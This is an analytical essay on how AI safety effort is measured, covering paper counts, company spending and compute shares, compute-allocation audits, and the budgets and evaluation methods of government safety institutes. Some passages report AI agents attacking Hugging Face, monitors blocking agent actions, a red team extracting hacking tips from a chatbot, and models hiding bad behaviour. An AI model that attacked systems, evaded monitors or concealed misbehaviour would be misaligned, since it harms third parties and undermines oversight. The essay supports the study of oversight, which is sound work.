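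The estimate that safety papers make up 2% of AI papers is now dated. ETO called safety research a "drop in the bucket" in its original post, *The state of global AI safety research*, and again a year later in *Still a drop in the bucket*, when it had data to the end of 2023. The field had grown quickly in the meantime, with an especially big jump in 2023. But a field can grow quickly without its share rising much if the rest of AI research grows at a similar rate. If safety papers and other AI papers both double, for example, safety's share stays at 2%.

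ETO's *AI safety* has newer figures, which run to 2024 but are broken down by country. Between 2019 and 2024, American organisations contributed to 11,829 English-language safety articles, or 21% of the world total, and Chinese organisations to 6,772, or 12%. China's yearly output grew by 365% over the period and America's by 66%. The original post found Chinese organisations less prominent in safety than in other AI research, but that gap may be closing given China's faster growth.

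These figures imply a world total of about 56,000 safety articles in six years, or more than 9,000 a year. If the 600 full-time technical researchers in the 2025 headcount had written all of them, each would have published about 16 papers a year. A few academics publish that many, but that isn't typical. ETO and the headcount plainly cover different fields. ETO's safety research must include thousands of papers by people whom the headcount leaves out, and whom its author might not consider safety researchers.

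### What counts as safety work

ETO acknowledges that it uses its own definition of AI safety, which it had to write before it could count anything. In *How we define AI safety*, it explains that the field has no authoritative journal, no single category in the main research repositories and no widely accepted standard for what belongs.

Other researchers have defined safety research differently. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists several earlier classifications. The most recent, by Delaney and colleagues, includes only technical safety research done before a company releases a model, while *Real-World Gaps* focuses on what happens after release. Monitoring how customers misuse a chatbot would therefore count in *Real-World Gaps* but not in the Delaney classification.

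Training a model to follow instructions is the hardest work to classify as either safety or commercial spending. A new language model has learned to continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers correct this by collecting ratings of its answers and training it to produce more of the kind that score well. This process teaches the model to refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe, but also to write a polite email and fix a spreadsheet, which is why people pay for it. The same staff may do all of this training in the same week, using the same chips.

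Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers. Thirty study how to keep control of models more capable than today's, 50 test models for dangerous abilities, and 120 train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The share of researchers working on safety is 3% if we count only the first group, 8% if we add the testers and 20% if we also add the trainers. A critic could accurately report 3% and the company 20%.

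A measure of preparedness should count the 120 who train chatbots to follow instructions, in proportion to how much their work lowers the chance of a catastrophe. They should be left out of a measure of whether the company heeded warnings about extinction risk. Their work is weak evidence of that, because a company that had never heard of the risk would still do this training to make a chatbot people would buy. The 30 researchers who study future models are much better evidence, since their work brings in little money today.

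There is a good argument for leaving some of the training out of both counts, because training that makes a model more useful may help the company build the next, more dangerous model sooner. But it would be unreasonable to exclude everything with commercial value. Aircraft maintenance is safety work even though airlines profit from preventing crashes.

Since no single definition will satisfy everyone, the best practice is to publish both a narrow and a wide count, list what each includes, and keep the definitions the same from year to year. Then even readers who dislike the definitions can see whether the counts are rising.

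### What the companies spend

Estimates of safety spending need a point of comparison, and in 2026 the public learned more about the costs of two frontier developers. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* put OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, against revenue of $13.07 billion. The figures come from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified, but OpenAI has not filed them with a regulator. Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. The total covers all of the company's activities, including serving customers, so OpenAI's research spending must be lower.

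Anthropic's figures are official because they come from its stock market prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.1 billion. Costs were therefore about $12.6 billion, including a $1.5 billion legal settlement.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that free access took at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. The equivalent figure for the first half of 2025 was $1.20 billion.

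Anthropic's spending on compute for safety research is presumably included in that $5.93 billion, combined with its spending on capabilities research. Tom's Hardware describes the company's main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, with no separate line for safety. Anthropic runs its compute as a single shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Some developers have separately stated how much compute safety research gets, which allows a more direct estimate than the accounts do.

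Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes one of these risks, that using AI to speed up the company's own research could make its models improve faster than its safety work. An investor weighing this risk would want to know how much Anthropic spends on improving its models and how much on safety, but the main cost lines don't show it.

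A prospectus may also be a poor guide to a company's commitment to safety. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, thought in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Investors generally like to hear that money is spent on things that earn more money. A company recruiting safety researchers has an incentive to play up its commitment to safety instead, so its recruitment material may be no more reliable.

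### How one sum produces very different ratios

Many figures are now available for calculating a ratio of safety spending to AI spending. The table compares two safety figures for 2025 with three measures of what the companies spend. The safety figures are Manifund's total for all funders and the $10 million that Schmidt Sciences alone gave.

| Compared with | All funders ($566 million) | Schmidt Sciences ($10 million) |
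|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use in 2025: about $2.4 billion | 1:4 | 1:240 |
| OpenAI's total costs in 2025: $34 billion | 1:60 | 1:3,400 |
| Anthropic's five largest compute contracts, average per year once delivered: $103 billion | 1:180 | 1:10,300 |

The $2.4 billion is twice Anthropic's minimum for the first half of 2025, so the true figure was probably higher. The $103 billion is an average that Tom's Hardware calculated by spreading most of the contracts evenly over their terms.

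The ratios in the right-hand column range from 1:240 to 1:10,300, although they all use the same safety figure. Ratios as far apart as 1:100 and 1:10,000 can therefore both be arithmetically correct, and people who quote them against each other may agree on all the facts. Using the total for all funders never produces a ratio near 1:10,000. Such a ratio requires counting only a small part of the safety effort, a very large part of the industry's spending, or both.

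Counting promised spending also inflates the industry's side of the ratio. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported up to $807 billion in agreements for compute over the coming decade, some of them conditional. Hindustan Times put the commitments Anthropic had made since the end of 2025 at $417 billion. Dividing one year of grants by ten years of contracts makes the ratio look about ten times worse than it should.

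All six ratios in the table are also flawed because the grants are not part of the spending they are compared with. Most of the money in Manifund's list goes to nonprofits, universities and individuals, while Anthropic and OpenAI pay their safety researchers from their own budgets. The ratios compare outside funding with one company's costs, so they could stay the same even if that company tripled its safety team. A real safety share would divide a company's spending on safety research by its spending on all research. Only that kind of figure can be fairly compared with the proposal that companies give a third of their research budgets to safety.

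The 2% and 400-person figures could be traced to the researchers who first published them, which showed what they had counted and when. A ratio given without a safety figure, a spending figure and a year can't be checked this way and is best ignored, however often people repeat it.

### Is it fair to compare safety research with data centres?

The biggest available denominator is the capital spending of the large technology companies, which build data centres for AI and much else. Many people object to comparing a data centre's whole cost with one year of researchers' salaries, because the data centre will last for years and may be used for work unrelated to AI, such as an insurer's payroll.

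The objection is valid for ratios that use unadjusted capital spending, and the adjustment can be large. If a company spends $100 billion on data centres that last five years, and uses 60% of their capacity to develop AI models, developing models costs $12 billion a year. The ratio of a $120 million safety budget to that annual cost is 1:100, compared with 1:833 if the full $100 billion is used.

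But leaving data centres out would be equally wrong, because frontier AI research uses an enormous amount of compute. According to Tom's Hardware's figures, at least 66% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, and no more than 27% on serving customers, down from up to 44% a year earlier. A comparison of research salaries alone would miss most of what Anthropic spends on making its models more powerful. The objection to counting data centres is much stronger for Amazon or Microsoft, which rent computers to all kinds of businesses, than for a company that only does AI.

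Capital spending also gives some advance notice that the world will need more protection, because new data centres will let companies train stronger models and run more copies of them. Protecting the extra copies need not cost much, since one good safeguard can work as well for a million copies of a model as for ten.

The choice of denominator hardly matters for one of the benchmarks in this debate. Even 1% of US GDP, well below the best budget in Jones's baseline case, is about $310 billion a year. All the grants in Manifund's list for 2025 add up to about 1/550 of that. Adding the missing safety budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't close the gap, because the two companies' total costs in 2025 were about $47 billion. Even if all of that had gone to safety, the total would still have been less than a sixth of $310 billion. Income that companies give up through delays could narrow the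 gap, but counts of grants, staff or papers would not include it.

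## Safety's share of compute inside the companies

Compute is in some ways a better guide to a frontier developer's priorities than money or job titles. A chip running a safety experiment can't train the next model at the same time, whereas a company can call an engineer a safety researcher without giving anything up. Companies also keep records of who uses their chips, because chips are expensive and nearly every team wants more of them.

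At OpenAI, researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company told the newspaper that researchers who didn't work on large language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this and said long-term research still took most of the company's compute. Neither side was talking specifically about safety, but a safety team at such a company has to compete for chips with colleagues who promise a better product.

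Outsiders can estimate part of how developers divide their compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes the research group's method for estimating how much compute five developers use for research and for inference (running finished models). Finding safety's share of the research compute requires access to the developer's own records.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

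The words "to date" limited the promise to the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 2% of the total by July 2025. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full while safety's share of its compute fell every year. It was also unclear how the promise applied over the four years. The team might have expected a fifth of the 2023 chips throughout, or a fixed amount of processing spread over the period, at about 5% a year.

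In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never come close to receiving 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Kahn's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell exactly how far short the company fell without a published record of the team's chip use.

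Keeping such a promise depends on the people who allocate compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes a New Yorker profile in which Altman explained why so many safety researchers had left. He said his "vibes" didn't really fit with much of traditional AI safety.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic gave a more recent figure on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) between 13 and 20 July went to safety work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work included alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend), interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and evaluations. Compute allocation was one of three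 measures Anthropic set out, along with how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

Training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, so 6% of R&D compute would be roughly 4% of all its compute. Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on those uses in the six months, and 6% of that is about $356 million. That is more than half of what all the funders in Manifund's list gave in the whole of 2025, and the grant totals don't include it. The calculation is rough, since one week in July may not represent six months, and the 6% estimate may define research differently from the accounts.

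A week is also a short sample. A large training run starting the following week would lower safety's share even if safety researchers kept the same amount of compute. Anthropic did the classification itself. It called the estimate conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, so the true share may be higher.

Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, which journalists reported in incompatible ways. Business Today and Infobae wrote that safety took 12% of the compute used in R&D that AI agents carry out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that all AI-driven R&D made up 12% of the company's R&D compute. The first reading is probably right, because it also fits Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, in which Ghaffary reported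 a range that depended on the type of research. But Ghaffary described the range as 6–12% of Anthropic's "computing resources", without limiting it to R&D. A reader could easily conclude that safety gets up to 12% of all Anthropic's compute, when the 6% estimate implies about 4%.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's clearest figure from 2026 is for monitoring its AI agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the monitoring systems OpenAI added after its models broke into Hugging Face increased compute use by about 20%. Comparing this figure with Anthropic's 6% does not show how much each company cares about safety.

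The 20% overhead is compute added to the work being monitored, so monitoring's share of total compute depends on how much of that work the company monitors. If it monitored everything, monitoring would take 20 of every 120 units, or 17% of the total. If it monitored half of the original work, monitoring would take about 9%. By November, OpenAI was monitoring frontier models in most of the settings where its staff and customers use them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

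Monitoring is also separate from research. It may stop an agent from attacking someone now, but researchers don't learn from it alone how to build an agent that wouldn't try. Monitoring may be the better use of chips if the goal is to prevent another break-in.

OpenAI has also reportedly moved 5–10% of its compute from training towards safety. The size of that shift doesn't show what safety's share was before or after it. A shift of five percentage points could raise the share from 1% to 6% or from 20% to 25%. The amount of compute moved also depends on whether the percentage refers to all compute or only to the compute used for training, which is less.

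| Figure | What counts as safety | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge: 20% | Research on controlling AI much smarter than people | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| Anthropic, July 2026: 6% | Alignment, interpretability, evaluations and similar work | One week of R&D compute |
| Anthropic, July 2026: 12% | The same work | R&D compute used by AI agents, on the likelier reading |
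| OpenAI, August 2026: 20% | Monitoring of AI agents | The compute used before monitoring |
| OpenAI, 2026: 5–10% (reported) | Work that received compute taken from training | Unclear |

No two rows measure the same kind of safety work as a share of the same total, so the figures can't show which company gives safety a larger share of its compute. They also can't show a trend at either company, because each covers a single period or a single change.

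### The delay and the reassigned staff

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model and move staff to safety work. These steps shift time and people rather than compute. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. At least 100 others, including some of the company's senior technical leaders, are now following them.

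These transfers are better evidence of changed priorities than new hires would be, because each one takes somebody away from building more capable models. A hundred people is also many compared with the outside headcounts described earlier. But we can't work out how the transfers change safety's share of staff without knowing how many people worked on safety before and how long the others will stay.

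Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The Associated Press reported that he called six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He also claimed that the company had many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead to serve its mission. thezvi replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and sometimes doesn't.

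When a company delays training a model, it could use the reserved chips to run safety experiments, serve customers, or test ideas that make the delayed model more capable. In the last case, the company would start training later but might not slow its progress much. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Regular figures for each use of compute would show how OpenAI used its chips in the meantime.

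### A way to publish the figures

Several proposals for slowing AI development depend on being able to check how companies use their compute. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on inference. IFP, a think tank, proposes encouraging developers to move resources from automated AI research that passes a danger threshold to safety or wider use of AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to check compute use.

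A company would begin by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would give the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), the type of chip, the time and the user. Entries for research jobs would also point to the code and data, and identify any AI agent that started the job. Entries for customer requests would include the model, the amount of text and whether the company will train on the exchange.

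The company then converts the hours into a common unit, because a new chip does more work per hour than an old one. It estimates how much compute sat idle, and it sorts the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, partly with AI and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases.

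Next, the company publishes the allocation, for example every two weeks. It explains its method, estimates its error rate and describes perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, which it picks at random in proportion to the compute they used. Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. The table gives Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example.

| Use of compute | Illustrative share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
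| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Even with all the numbers available, this imaginary company could accurately report several different safety shares. Non-capabilities R&D is 4% of all compute but 6% of R&D compute. If the company counts the safeguard classifiers as safety work, those figures become 8% and 11%. If it publishes the whole table, readers can calculate whichever share they prefer and do the same for other companies.

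The 6% matches Anthropic's estimate, but the definitions differ. A project that makes a model both safer and more useful might count as safety work at Anthropic, while Dean and Larsen would put it under capabilities. Their non-capabilities category could also include research unrelated to safety.

### Could a company cheat?

A company under pressure to slow down would have a reason to describe capabilities work as something else. Even without lying, staff who know which label their managers prefer may choose it in every doubtful case. Dean and Larsen therefore think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the rules, but this is an estimate, and nobody has yet run such a system.

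If the 6% refers to all of a company's compute, the method would detect large changes much better than small ones. Dean and Larsen's second example shows a company that has slowed down, with 20% of its compute in capabilities work, compared with 66% before (counting the customer data used in training). An auditor who might be wrong by 6 points could easily confirm that 46-point drop. But they could not confirm that non-capabilities R&D had risen from 4% to 8%, because the possible error is larger than the rise. The method may therefore be more useful for checking a cap on capabilities research than a promise to slightly increase safety research.

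The random sample of projects would help detect smaller evasions. If 10% of the compute in the non-capabilities category belonged elsewhere, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45%. An auditor would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

Dean and Larsen propose putting the disclosures first in the frameworks that developers publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. The disclosures would later move to financial filings or another channel with real penalties for false statements. Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive who might be liable for the numbers would want staff to check them carefully.

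Outside checking of this kind seems feasible. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon, through audits or records that are hard to falsify. Estimates like Epoch AI's could also reveal when a company's log leaves out a large amount of compute.

Getting the results published may be harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from an unusually open review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. Compute shares should be easier to publish, since a rival learns little from knowing that 4% of the chips ran safety experiments, and Anthropic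 has already released its own estimate.

### When a low share is reasonable

Anthropic points out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. Planning how to deal with an escaped model, for example, takes little compute, while training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips. A low share for safety could therefore be efficient if safety researchers already get all the compute they can use. If that comes to 6%, giving them the third of R&D budgets that Bengio and colleagues asked for would mostly leave chips idle.

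This also explains how Amodei could write in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, five days before the company published the 6% figure. He counted public communication and work on regulation among those efforts, and neither needs much compute.

But the objection holds only if safety researchers have enough compute, and Leike's complaint suggests that OpenAI's team did not. A developer could show whether its safety teams have enough by publishing how often it refuses their requests for compute and how long they wait, alongside the same figures for other teams. A 6% share may be enough if the developer rarely refuses those requests, but a low share is a sign of neglect if safety teams wait weeks while other teams start the same day.

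The objection will also get weaker as AI takes over more of the research. By August 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D, with people supervising. When an agent reads the transcripts and writes the code, the company uses compute for work it used to pay people to do. The 12% figure, on its more likely reading, is already some evidence of this shift, since safety's share of the compute used by agents was twice its share of R&D compute overall. Large training runs use many chips per researcher, so the overall figure may understate safety's share of the work done by people and agents.

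### Whether safety research keeps pace

Safety's share of compute measures effort, and the same effort can produce different amounts of progress in safety and capabilities research. Suppose AI tools double the output of capabilities research but raise the output of safety research by only 20%. If a company keeps safety's share at 6%, safety research will fall behind, and the company will have to raise the share to nearly 10% to restore the old balance.

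Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics that could detect this. They think safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure. A benchmark can measure whether a model has become better at coding, but a model that hides its bad behaviour can look safer without being safer.

The most direct metrics compare safety research with capabilities research. A company can test how well its AI systems do on each kind of task, and ask staff on both sides how much faster AI makes them, though staff may misjudge their own speed. Randomised trials, in which some people do a task with AI and others without it, would give the best evidence but take much more effort. Chan and colleagues would also track the number of researchers and the distribution of compute, and they warn that no single metric is enough.

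Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. AI can free researchers to check more work, but a company may ask them to build more capable models instead. Relevant metrics include how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, how many errors get past human reviewers, and how often AI systems try to subvert their instructions.

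Anthropic has published some evidence of this kind. In August, its automated monitor analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. About 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. These numbers could mean that the agents nearly always behave well or that the monitor misses most of the bad behaviour. Checking decisions that the monitor allowed would help distinguish between these explanations.

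For now, the public evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from the companies, in what CSET's *When AI Builds AI* calls "patchy, voluntary releases". Chan and colleagues suggest that developers report sensitive metrics, including how they distribute compute, to governments in confidence, and that governments might publish industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets, but a total could rise while one developer cut its safety research, and the public would not know which one.

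## Government institute budgets and country readiness scores

A government that collects confidential figures from AI developers needs people who can judge whether the figures are believable. Several countries employ such people in safety institutes. These institutes spend public money, so their budgets are easier to find than a company's safety spending. But the budgets are easy to misquote, because governments often announce several years of funding as a single sum.

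### Putting the budgets on a yearly basis

The budget of the UK's institute causes the most confusion, since figures of about £50 million, £66 million, £100 million, £240 million and £360 million all circulate. The AI Security Institute itself reports funding of £66 million per financial year. The £240 million covers four years, or £60 million a year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the £240 million as part of a £2 billion settlement for AI. Highways Magazine dated that settlement to the years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, and the UK government later listed the same £240 million among its research allocations for that period. The £6 million difference between the two annual figures may come from another part of the institute's department, or the £66 million may describe a different year.

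*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) compared the British institute's £360 million with the roughly $10 million that the American institute would receive "this year". The article gave no period for the British figure, but it can't be a yearly budget, because it is more than five times the yearly budget the institute reports. Britain spends about $88 million a year, or about nine times as much as the United States. Using the full £360 million, which is $480 million at the newspaper's exchange rate, would wrongly put the ratio at 48.

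In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Chancellor included the money in his Budget a few days later, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Neither report gives the period the money covers. The £120 million and the earlier £240 million add up to £360 million, but The New York Times published its figure five months before the new pledge.

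The institute's current yearly budget is £60 million, not £50 million or £100 million. The £100 million figure could have come from the same October package, which gives that amount to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body. But the institute may soon get £100 million a year. If the government spreads the extra £120 million evenly over the three financial years after this one, the institute will get £40 million a year on top of its current £60 million.

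| Institute | Sum | Period | Per year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | One year | £66 million | Current budget, by its own account |
| The same, 2025 Spending Review | £240 million | Four years | £60 million | Allocated |
| The same, October 2026 Budget | £120 million | Not stated | Unknown | Announced |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | $10 million | Received |
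| The same, bill in Congress | $20 million | Each year | $20 million | Proposed |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$30 million | Four years | A$7.5 million | Announced |

The rows for one institute should not be added together, because the amounts may overlap. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the British institute got £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. From 2026–27 onwards, most of that annual budget presumably comes out of the £240 million, although the wording suggests that the two sums are separate.

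The last column matters most in the United States, where a law can create a body and specify a sum for it, but the body can't spend anything until Congress appropriates the money. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million a year. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment, and Michael Kratsios, the president's top science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more money.

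The hearing took place in the week that OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, and Obernolte cited the attack as a reason for urgency. Counting the statements of agreement would suggest that the government heeds warnings, but CAISI's budget hasn't changed in three years.

Australia announced its institute in November 2025. An opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, objects that the British institute receives 16 times as much funding. That ratio is about right if both figures cover four years and a pound is worth two Australian dollars. The article calls for the government to spend up to A$100 million a year, mainly on the grounds that testing and compliance work will become a valuable industry, which a government could accept without believing any of the warnings about catastrophe.

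The table leaves out the institutes of Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, so it does not give a world total. It also leaves out the EU AI Office, whose budget would be hard to compare with the others because the Office also enforces a law.

### Comparing an institute with a developer

Anthropic's costs in 2025 were about $12.6 billion, roughly 143 times the British institute's budget of £66 million (about $88 million). Anthropic spent the equivalent of the institute's yearly budget every two and a half days, and of CAISI's every seven hours. The periods don't match exactly because the British financial year starts in April, but shifting either by a few months would not change the comparison much.

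Comparing a government institute's budget with an AI company's spending makes the gap look more alarming than it is, because the institute has to test models but not train them. A crash-test laboratory can find out that a car is dangerous without owning a car factory. If Anthropic doubled its spending on customer service next year, the institute's budget would look smaller by comparison, but its job would be no harder.

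The £66 million also excludes the British AI Security Institute's access to publicly funded compute. The institute lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth, but that is the value of the whole programme, which other researchers also use.

The institute seems to find a lot for its budget. The New York Times reported that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and that its red team (staff who attack a system to expose its weaknesses) took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems. It is more useful to ask whether an institute has the model access, expertise and compute it needs to test properly than to compare budgets, because the ratio between two budgets doesn't measure these results.

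### Access and staff

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it held back from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The Pearls and Irritations article attributes Australia's lack of access to funding, but Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so it might have missed out whatever its budget.

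A larger budget probably helps an institute get access to models indirectly, since a company has more reason to share a model with testers who are likely to find something. But the company decides whether to give access. Even with ten times its budget, the British institute would still have no regulatory power, and developers would still not tell its researchers how they train their best models.

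The timing of access also matters, because developers keep changing a model after the first version. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Anthropic later supplied a newer version. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports that this version became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks from start to finish. If the institute had seen only the first version, its reassuring result on Cooling Tower would have been out of date without anybody knowing.

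The institute has more than 100 technical employees, and all except senior leaders can earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. If 100 of them earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the yearly budget. The institute's difficulty in hiring therefore has more to do with pay rules than with the size of its budget. A larger budget under the same rules would buy more compute and grants, but not necessarily better testers.

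CAISI's main obstacle to hiring is its small budget. The whole $10 million would pay about 50 people at the British maximum salary, with nothing left for pensions, offices or chips. Kratsios told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and hoped to attract them for short "tours of duty". This may work well for a few years at a time, but it also means that an institute keeps losing people just as they have learned the job, often to the companies they were testing.

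### How a cheap test can miss a dangerous ability

An institute with good access and good staff can still get a wrong answer if it stops its tests too early. For example, when an AI agent tries to break into a practice computer, the tester limits how many tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) it can use. If the agent reaches the limit, the tester records a failure, even though the agent may have been close to succeeding.

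In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* showed how much the token limit affects the results of hacking tests. It measured models by their "80% time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes four times out of five. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it was about 14 hours. An official who saw only the first figure would underestimate the models' time horizon by a factor of about seven.

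The token limit distorts results most on long tasks. The institute found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. A fixed limit therefore gives a model a fair chance at short tasks but cuts it off during long ones, which are usually the ones that worry governments. One of the institute's simulated company networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through, and no model did so with fewer than 30 million tokens.

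Newer models make better use of a large token limit than older ones do, so tests with a small limit understate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in the hacking horizon was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A government that relied on tests with a small limit would underestimate how much protection it needs, and the error would grow with each new model.

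McFadyen and colleagues ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, including software, mathematics, medicine and hacking, and gave each model five attempts at every task. In most of the tests, they let a model submit up to 999 answers and had it summarise its earlier work whenever its memory filled up. They deliberately used simple methods, so someone who tailored the setup to one kind of attack might get better performance from the same model.

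The result has caveats. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual token limit, probably because a model can't check a diagnosis the way it can check whether a program runs. In the hacking tests, the model learned whether each attempt had worked, although a real attacker often learns that too. The institute also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set.

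Even an expensive test may measure a danger that many criminals could afford. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, 50 million tokens would cost $100, which is not much for work that would take a skilled hacker 14 hours. The price is also likely to fall.

The same invented price gives a rough idea of how much money an institute needs. The hacking set in the McFadyen paper has 71 tasks, so five attempts at each with the full 50 million tokens would cost at most $35,500 per model, which even CAISI could afford. If an institute wanted to test whether a model can do a week's work, using 100 tasks with five attempts at each and 5 billion tokens per attempt, it would pay $5 million per model, or half of CAISI's yearly budget. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quoted the UK institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations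 may be expensive".

The institute is looking for a way to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones. Until it finds one that works, a fixed cash budget will buy less and less testing, because finding the limits of better models takes longer tasks. This is a stronger argument for increasing institute budgets than the 143 to 1 ratio, because it is based on what the tests cost.

### Scoring the readiness of 24 countries

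Budgets show how much a government spends, but not whether anyone has to report an accident or who takes charge in an emergency. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, is meant to cover these other parts of preparedness. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions.

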